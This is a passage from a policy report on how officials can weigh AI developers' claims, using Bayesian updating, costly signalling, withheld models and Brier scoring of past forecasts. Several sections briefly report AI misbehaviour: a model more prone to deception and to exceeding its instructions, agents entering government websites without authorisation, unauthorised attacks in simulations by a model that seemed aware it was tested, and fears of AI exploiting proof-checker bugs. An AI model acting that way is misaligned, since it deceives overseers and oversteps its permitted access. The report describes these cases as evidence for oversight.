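90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

Suppose a regulator thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that developers would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true (0.9 / 0.6, the likelihood ratio), so it raises the regulator's estimate to about 14%. The size of the increase depends most on how often developers would make the claim when it is false. If that rate fell from 60% to 30%, the estimate would rise to 25%, and at 10% it would reach 50%. An outside evaluator would seldom confirm a false claim, so its report could move the estimate much further.

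Silence can be more informative than speech. If developers with the system stay quiet only 10% of the time, and those without it stay quiet 40% of the time, then silence lowers the official's estimate that a developer has the system from 10% to under 3%. As with modest statements, people learn more when a speaker passes up the chance to boast.

Some companies would keep a real breakthrough secret from rivals, or at a government's request. Suppose that developers with a transformative system announce it only half the time, and that developers without one claim to have it 60% of the time. If an official's initial estimate that a company has the system is 10%, an announcement lowers it to about 8.5%, and silence raises it to about 12%. Before drawing any conclusion from a company's silence, the official has to judge how likely the company would be to keep a breakthrough secret.

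Repeating a claim adds very little evidence. An official who treated five announcements as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would end up at about 46%. But if a company that makes the claim once always repeats it, the last four announcements add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 14%. Similar claims from several developers are stronger evidence, though weaker than they seem, because those companies read the same research and raise money from the same investors.

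### Where the models fail

Sobel and Crawford assume that the developer knows exactly how powerful its system is. Real developers can be wrong about their own work, as the programmers in METR's trial were about their own speed. Discounting for bias doesn't correct this error, because the developer isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Clark is probably sincere. He wrote that he had come to his view "reluctantly", after a decade of watching more computing power produce new abilities. In December 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled in one spot, crashing and catching fire, to collect the same points over and over instead of finishing the race. They were publicly worrying about AI pursuing the wrong goal years before Anthropic existed, which makes it unlikely that they invented the worry to shape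 state laws in 2025.

A developer's sincerity adds less to the credibility of its claims than one might hope. People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to found or join AI companies, and they would make such forecasts whether or not they were right. In the Bayesian example, a company full of sincere believers could produce the 60% rate of false announcements without anyone lying.

The models also treat the developer as one person, but its staff may disagree, as Anthropic's did about the quality of Claude's code. An official who hears only from the chief executive will miss such differences. Asking several people helps most if they are biased in different directions. Lu's *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders who may observe the truth slightly differently. Lu found that a listener does well to consult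 senders with small, opposite biases, although even they don't reveal everything.

An official might compare the claims of an employee who owns shares with those of a researcher at a rival, or of a former employee who has sold their shares. Ten current employees with similar shareholdings would probably all err in the same direction.

Real announcements mix cheap talk with checkable facts. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, simulated this with AI models, some making claims about job candidates, insurance cases and used cars, and others deciding which claims to pay to verify. The models making claims switched between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the other side could check. Legal penalties have a similar effect on people, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines situations between those where people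 can lie freely and those where they must tell the truth. A developer that would face a lawsuit over a false figure can still put its exaggeration into a forecast.

In practice, the hardest problem is that the official doesn't know b, the developer's bias. Suppose the official thinks a developer wants a response 0.1 too strong, and so answers "high" with 0.65. If the developer instead fears regulation and wants a response 0.1 too weak, and its listeners understood this, it would say "high" only when the true level was above 0.7, and the right response would be 0.85. An official who has the direction wrong would therefore underreact to a real warning, and would also take "low" to mean about 0.15 when it meant about 0.35.

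Jiang models part of this problem using stock analysts. Investors don't know whether an analyst wants to inform them or to push the share price up. They can therefore believe bad news, which an analyst pushing the price up would not give them, but they can't fully believe good news.

Officials can apply the same test, but they first have to decide what counts as bad news for the developer. When a company is about to sell shares, bad news is usually an admission that a model failed or that progress is slower than people think, while for a company trying to avoid a new law, it is an admission that its model is dangerous. Anthropic was in both positions in 2026, so officials would have to assess its claims under each assumption and treat the difference between the two results as part of the uncertainty.

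## What a developer's costly actions reveal

Officials can learn more from an action than from a statement if the action would have been too expensive for a developer whose claim was false. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, arguing that employers could learn something about applicants from their degrees even if students learned nothing useful at university. Able people find studying easier, so a degree may be worth the effort only for them.

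The same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds a model it calls too dangerous to release. Suppose that being believed is worth 5 to the developer. If the danger is real, withholding costs only 2, because lawsuits and blame would have wiped out most of the profit from a release. If the model is harmless, withholding costs 8. A truthful developer therefore gains 3 by withholding and a bluffer loses 3, so only the truthful one withholds, and the official can believe it.

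Suppose the developer can sell the model to a few chosen customers while withholding it from everyone else. If those sales cut the bluffer's cost from 8 to 3, bluffing brings a profit of 2. Both kinds of developer then withhold, and the official learns nothing from the withholding. The same happens if the cost stays at 8 but being believed becomes worth 9, as it might just before a share offering.

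*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) states that when AI agents advertise their skills to one another, honest and dishonest advertisers behave differently if a dishonest one would lose more than it gained by keeping up a false claim. By the same logic, even a billion-dollar sacrifice by a developer proves nothing if a bluffer would have made it too.

Officials rarely know these costs exactly. If every truthful developer would withhold, and a third of bluffing developers could also profit by withholding, then withholding is three times as likely when the claim is true. An official who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 25% after seeing the developer withhold.

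The example assumes that the harmless model would have sold well. A developer gives up little by withholding a mediocre model, so withholding is poor evidence that a model is powerful. It is better evidence of danger once customers or outside testers have confirmed that people would pay for the model.

### Belief, truth and future conduct

A developer's costly action may show that it believes a claim, that the claim is true, or that it will act on the claim. Belief is the easiest of these to establish. A developer decides whether to withhold a model based on what it expects to happen after release, so one that wrongly believes its model is dangerous will withhold it just as readily as one that is right. To judge whether the claim is true, an official also needs to know how good the developer's tests are.

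A company that sincerely delays a model in August may still change its mind in September. The political scientist James Fearon addressed this problem in 1997, in work on how governments make threats believable. A government can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, and it cannot recover that money whatever it does next. It can also tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass it only if it backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

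*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended this list to four kinds of signal and applied them to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | One of CSET's examples | A frontier developer's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A published capability threshold |
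| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Large investments in testing facilities | Rebuilding a research network to make it secure |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems | Running monitors for as long as a model is in use |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Safety work that later makes the model easier to sell |

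CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread a signal if they lack the background to assess the capability behind it.

### Models that developers held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

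Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. The news broke the day before its annual conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had plenty to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It also intended to build later versions on the same base model, so it did not have to write off the whole project.

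If OpenAI had been disappointed with the model for ordinary reasons and blamed safety instead, it would probably have chosen a more flattering explanation than a model that deceives people. But OpenAI did have reason to look responsible that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The episode is still fairly good evidence that OpenAI believed its test results and would give up a launch because of them at least once, but it is little evidence of how powerful the model was.

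OpenAI had also slowed GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, and published more about what that involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It also began monitoring its most capable models more closely, and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

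The pause was short. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, restarted the large run on August 28, and launched the model in early September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", the headline of Axios' report on the debut (2026). A developer that was bluffing could easily accept a few weeks' delay before a launch like that. The monitoring would be harder to fake, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it and an auditor could look for it in the computing records.

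The delay also shows why officials should separate whether a developer believes a claim from whether the claim is true. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of the company's tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while an earlier model did so 56% of the time. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The tests differed, and Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. OpenAI may have believed its assurance, but the expensive delay did not make that assurance reliable.

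Anthropic's best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public when it published the model's *System Card* (2026) on April 7. In a risk report, Anthropic said that some customers had access to a limited preview and that its own staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. In late May, the company said stronger safeguards would let it offer models of this level to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

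Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Amodei later defended his company's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months. This is close to the case in which limited sales reduce the bluffer's cost. Anthropic lost the general market for a while but kept some customers and all the benefit to its own research. Investors were not put off either. The company's value rose from about $380 billion in April (Fortune, 2026) to $965 billion by May. Revenue was growing fast, so it is unclear how much of the increase, if any, came from the withheld model.

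A company with a weak model would have struggled to fake this, since the chosen customers would have noticed. A company with a strong but harmless model could have done it quite cheaply. So the episode supports the claim that Mythos was unusually capable more strongly than the claim that it was too dangerous to sell.

Officials should not assume that a developer is showing restraint whenever it doesn't release a model. In August Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger system, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. The company told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff were still using Model 2 heavily, so any risk from internal use remained.

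### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects.

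This went further than some readers of Anthropic's S-1 had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

Six weeks may still have been cheap. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would eventually raise revenue by a quarter, which is an invented figure, then getting it six weeks late costs about $1.9 billion in sales:

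6 × 0.25 × $1.3 billion ≈ $1.9 billion

A one-dollar rise in the share price adds more than $17 billion to the company's value, about nine times the lost sales. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the announcement, though its headline mistakes a delay in training for a delay in release. Comparing these figures leaves out the risk that a rival gets ahead during the six weeks, which could cost the company far more than the lost sales. Even so, the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company expected investors to welcome it.

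A developer can fake such a delay most easily when its project is already late. If the chips or the data had not been ready in November, Anthropic could have described an ordinary delay as caution. Its planning documents from October would settle whether it did, and staff records would show whether the 100 people really changed jobs. Regulators will also learn more in January, because Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

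### Computing contracts

Developers spend far more on computing power than they have ever given up for safety. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Signing such contracts does not necessarily mean that a developer is nearly certain transformative AI is coming.

A simple calculation shows how little certainty a buyer needs. Suppose that a contract costs 10 and brings in 40 if a transformative capability arrives. If it doesn't, ordinary customers still use the chips and the developer gets back 8. With p as the probability of the capability, the contract pays if

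40p + 8(1 − p) > 10

This means p > 1/16, or about 6%. A developer that signs shows that it puts the chance above 6%, but it may still think the capability will probably never arrive. If ordinary customers would bring in 11 instead of 8, the contract would be profitable even at p = 0.

Large spending is therefore good evidence that a developer expects future revenue and much weaker evidence about any particular capability. Spending is slightly more informative in Anthropic's case, because the company's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. But the same chips would also serve customers who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

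Shareholders and lenders would bear much of the loss if the investment failed, so an executive can commit to it with less conviction than its size suggests. A company with $800 billion in commitments also needs investors to keep believing in it, which gives it more reason to exaggerate after signing. An official should ask how much the company would owe for cancelling each contract and whether it could resell the capacity.

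### Published safety thresholds

Any developer can publish a capability threshold at almost no expense. The threshold constrains the developer only if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it, and both leading developers have left themselves room to depart from theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Anthropic revised its pledge so that it would hold back dangerous AI only while it believed it had "a significant lead" (Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, quoting Axios). Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, so a breach would be very hard to prove.

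A developer takes on a cost when it announces that it has crossed a capability threshold. After OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities, it limited the most advanced features to a small group of testers and warned customers that extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A company with a harmless model would lose business by imposing these restrictions, but the "critical" label would also make its model more attractive to buyers of cybersecurity tools.

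Laws can make it more expensive for a developer to break a commitment. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its safety practices match California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. A commitment enforceable by fines that large is decent evidence of what a company will do, whether or not the company believes in the danger the commitment addresses.

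### Offers to pause if rivals do

Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers took a similar position by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They risked little by signing, since their employers were hardly hostile to the statement. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

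In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose a developer gets 1 if everyone races, 3 if everyone pauses, 4 if it races while its rivals pause, and 0 if it pauses alone. This developer would offer to pause if its rivals did, and then it would cheat. Another developer, more afraid of a disaster, might value racing alone at only 2 and would keep its promise. A third might expect to win the race and so value everyone racing at 3.5. It doesn't want a pause, but it can still offer one if it is confident that a rival will refuse.

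All three developers make the same offer, so an official can't tell from it which kind of developer is speaking. If inspections ensure that nobody can cheat without being caught, the first developer can no longer get 4 and would honestly prefer 3 to 1, while the third would start finding fault with the inspections. An official can therefore learn more from how a developer negotiates over verification than from the offer itself.

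The cost of an offer to pause also depends on how likely rivals are to accept it. If pausing would cost a developer 50 and it sees a 2% chance of having to pause, the expected cost of the offer is 1. Amodei's November essay suggests that he thinks the chance is low. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing that the industry should slow down.

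Officials can make a developer's offer to pace development more costly by accepting it. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A developer that meant its offer could reply with a draft agreement, a list of what inspectors might see, and a date, while replying with another essay would give lawmakers reason to doubt the offer.

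### Whether withholding a model is publicity

Many people suspect that calling a model too dangerous to release is the best marketing an AI company could have. They can point to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, which brought a modest text generator a great deal of attention. Fortune suggested in April that Anthropic's unusual stance on Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run.

Jackson answered, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, that many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building, and that OpenAI would have noticed investors reacting badly to talk of safety problems. His argument works better for OpenAI in September than for Anthropic in November, when the shares went up. Amodei has also weakened one defence of Anthropic, that his warnings hurt the company by turning the public against AI. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he denied that such warnings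 were the main cause of the public's hostility and blamed a general distrust of companies and governments. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic less than its critics think.

The two readings predict different things, mostly in documents that a company does not publish.

| Evidence | If the aim was mainly publicity | If the developer feared the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal messages before the decision | Marketing staff propose it | Safety staff propose it and others object to the cost |
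| Customers with early access | Those who pay most or attract attention | Those who can repair the flaws that the model finds |
| Changes before general release | Few that outsiders can detect | Safeguards that testers find harder to break |
| Restraint that nobody outside knew about | None | Some |

Private restraint is the most telling kind because it earns no publicity. Amodei's four months may include some private restraint. The public learned of Mythos in the spring, so an official could ask Anthropic when the four months began and what the company gave up before outsiders knew of the model.

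The safeguards are easier to check. Anthropic said on May 28 that it had made "swift progress" on them, and four days later it announced its confidential filing for a share sale. Anthropic may have solved a problem, or it may have wanted a strong product on the market before it met investors. If testers attacked the April and summer versions in the same way and found the later one much harder to misuse, the first explanation would become a good deal more likely.

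## Scoring developers on their past claims

A developer that gives up money for a belief may still be wrong, so officials also need to know how often its beliefs have turned out right. Executives at frontier developers have made dated predictions for years, and some of the dates have passed. Officials can use this record to assess the executives' judgement as well as their honesty, which matters because most of them seem to mean what they say.

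### Keeping the record

The official starts by copying the exact words, noting the speaker, date and forum, and saving the page, because company pages change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the launch post and found that its benchmark figures changed during the afternoon. The score for an Anthropic model fell from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in an embargoed draft and 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI called such adjustments normal, but an official who had saved only one version couldn't tell which figure to hold the company to.

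Next, the official writes down what would count as true, before anyone knows the outcome. In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of "the code", without saying whose. Redwood Research later took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and counted lines merged into shared code, including code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Someone who wanted a particular result could have counted all the software in the world to make the forecast fail, or every throwaway script to make it succeed. Redwood's reading looks fair, but it chose that reading seven months after the forecast, when it already had a view of the answer.

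A grading rule can also test the wrong thing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on an anonymous website, gives a grading rule for each prediction it lists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site graded this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows hospitals still wanted radiologists, but not whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which was Hinton's main prediction.

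Finally, regulators should list a developer's reports of present results separately from its forecasts, because a combined average would hide its record on each. A developer that reports a false result was careless or dishonest, since it could have checked, while one that misses a forecast may only have been unlucky.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts in 1950, and forecasters still use it. For each forecast, take the probability that the forecaster gave, f, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference over N forecasts:

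B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose a developer makes five claims at 80% confidence and two come true. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

(2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.40

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so an official would have done better to ignore the developer. The developer's main fault was overconfidence; it would have scored 0.24 if it had said 40% every time.

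The formula also rewards honesty. An executive who privately puts an event at 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60%, and a worse score of 0.33 by saying 90%.

Executives seldom give probabilities, so the official has to convert their words into numbers, using one scale for everybody. On the scale used here, "for sure" means 95% and "probably" means 70%. "May" and "could" get no number, so forecasts that use them go on a separate list of unscorable claims. The length of that list is also worth recording.

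In January 2025, for example, Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. So, in effect, does Newport in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, where he describes an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. But Newport complains that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents, so the verdict depends on whether programmers count as the workforce. Because Altman wrote only "may", he could have defended the claim whatever happened.

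### Claims that have come due

These eight claims come from four companies and one executive's carmaker. They are famous, so they are a poor sample of everything the companies have said.

| Claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, April 2019: Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | Forecast | None in 2020. A small service began in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars | Missed |
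| Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Forecast | At the end of 2025, AI agents still failed at routine office tasks | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Forecast | About 50% of Anthropic's merged code after seven months, and more than 80% after fourteen | Missed the date |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | Goal | OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
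| OpenAI, December 2024: its o3 model scores over 25% on the FrontierMath test | Present result | The released o3 scored about 10% in an outside test | Never settled |
| Google DeepMind, July 2025: its model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Present result | The contest's own graders marked its answers at 35 points out of 42 | True |
| OpenAI, October 2025: GPT-5 found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems | Present result | Other people had already published the solutions | False |
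| Anthropic, November 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Present result | Outside mathematicians confirmed it within a day | True |

All three forecasts missed their dates. On the scale above, Musk's two give him a Brier score of about 0.70. That score depends only on whether his timetable came true, while the judges who considered his self-driving forecasts asked whether he believed it, so neither result settles the other question.

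Amodei made his forecast on March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Redwood inferred from "three to six months" that he thought it about 65% likely within six, which gives a score of 0.42. The forecast failed, but Claude's share did climb steeply from only a few percent just before he spoke, though later than he predicted. A sceptic who expected the share to stay at 5% would have been much further from the truth. Officials should therefore believe the direction of Amodei's forecast but distrust its date, and they should record how late a forecast was as well as whether it failed.

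At the same event, he also said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer. The four-year period ends in March 2029. Because he gave a number, this is among the few executive forecasts that officials can score without first converting words into a probability.

OpenAI's research intern is harder to grade. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) described the goal as an "intern-level" assistant, which could mean many things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the term in the same post that announced success. The definition was a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research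 Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded itself.

The evidence in the post is mixed. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents by mid-August, which shows that researchers found them useful but not that the agents could do an intern's job. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in at least once. An intern also needs help, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but "a few days" is much longer than eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Officials could write their own test for that goal now, before anyone knows the result.

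### The o3 score

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said that o3 could score over 25% on it in "aggressive" computing settings, when every other model scored under 2%. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), the research institute Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, in which the released model scored about 10%.

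Chen and Epoch were measuring different things, so the claim was not necessarily false. A report carried by BusinessGhana noted that Epoch had used 290 problems from a newer version of the test, while an older version had 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, had examined a preview of o3 and found that every released version used less computing power than the preview. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the product for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* sensibly concluded that people should be careful with results from unpublished models.

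Nobody disproved Chen's figure or confirmed it outside OpenAI. Customers who expected the December model got a weaker one. Epoch AI was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had paid for the test. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and admitted that it had not explained the relationship clearly enough. Epoch still published a result that embarrassed its funder, which counts in its favour.

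### Erdős and Riemann

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists which of Paul Erdős's hundreds of mathematical problems are open. In October 2025 people working with GPT-5 used it to search for existing solutions. An early post on X made clear that the model had "solved" one problem by finding a 20-year-old solution. The mathematician Mark Sellke then qualified the claim less clearly, writing that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* shows that Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, dropped the qualification by calling them ten "previously unsolved" problems.

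Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. The public learned the truth quickly because Bloom, the one person who knew exactly what the list meant, happened to reply.

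OpenAI's later record on such problems is much better. In May 2026 it announced that an AI model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and the result was real. In September it solved a far more prestigious problem about the equations of fluid flow. An official who had stopped trusting OpenAI's claims about mathematics in October 2025 would have dismissed both results.

On November 20, 2026, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The timing made the announcement look very much like sales talk, and the next day the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math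 problems* (2026) was still cautious in its headline. Mathematicians confirmed the proof that same day, so the company's motives were no longer a reason to doubt it.

Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, but that alone would not have been enough. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

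- Does the code state the right theorem? Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is plainly false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a public library that experts had checked.
- Does the code run without errors? Alpöge's 17 million lines did, and dozens of people reproduced the result.
- Does it prove that theorem and not a similar one? Two separate programs compared the statements and found them identical.
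- Is the proof valid? Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The last question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI do this unprompted, but he had built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. Volunteers ran it on Alpöge's files.

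Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the check (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days after the release, Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

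An official can be sure of a result long before anybody can explain it. Nobody had to understand the proof to confirm it, and two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

The checks were quick because mathematicians had agreed on the statement beforehand and because Alpöge released all the evidence in a form that others could test without his help. Developers can say "checked in Lean" even when these conditions aren't met. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader would assume it did.

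Even a perfect proof leaves part of the announcement unchecked. The files don't show how much of the thinking Claude did and how much Alpöge did, or whether the same ability extends to other work. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Scoring the sceptics

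Officials will usually hear forecasts from both executives and sceptics, and they should score them by the same rules. Williams reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so its proof gives the forecast a score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. That is a very poor score, although events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. His guess was 24 years off, but it goes on the unscorable list because he gave no probability.

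The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, publishes dated predictions every year, which is to his credit. At the end of 2025 Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct. If high confidence means 90%, his Brier score is about 0.06:

(16 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 17 ≈ 0.06

He was grading himself, as OpenAI was with its research intern. Some of his predictions were also easy, such as the one that nobody would build AGI in 2025. A person who predicts every year that nothing enormous will happen can score very well until the year it does, so the fair comparison is with someone who always makes that forecast. It also helps to write down the opposite of each prediction and ask which version describes the year better.

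Marcus was right and Musk was wrong on the question where they disagreed directly, as Marcus had quoted Musk's forecast and predicted the reverse. But Marcus also wrote at the end of 2025 that many would agree AI had reached "a point of diminishing returns for scaling", meaning that bigger models were no longer much better. That claim can't be scored, and neither can the executives' claims that use "could" and "may". Sceptics did well in 2025 but badly on mathematics in 2026, so an official who had checked only their 2025 record would have trusted them too much.

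### How much weight a record can bear

The main difficulty is that few claims have come due. For the developer with two hits out of five, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get exactly that score about 5% of the time, while one who is right half the time would get it about 31% of the time. The poorer forecaster is about six times as likely to produce this result, which is fairly strong evidence from just five claims. A single miss is only 2.5 times as likely from the poorer forecaster. The sixfold figure assumes that the claims are independent, and they rarely are. If progress is slower than Amodei expects, for example, all his forecasts will run late.

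The choice of claims can determine the score. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, one had come true. Loud predictions are probably less accurate than quiet ones, so this should not be read as a 20% success rate for the industry. Companies, by contrast, choose claims that make them look more accurate. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei judged that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With an allowance that wide, his code forecast could not be judged wrong until late 2027. A fairer method is to choose the documents first, for example every earnings call and every signed essay by the chief executive, and score every forecast in them.

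The record should also include understatements. METR concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The worked case later in this report covers this finding.

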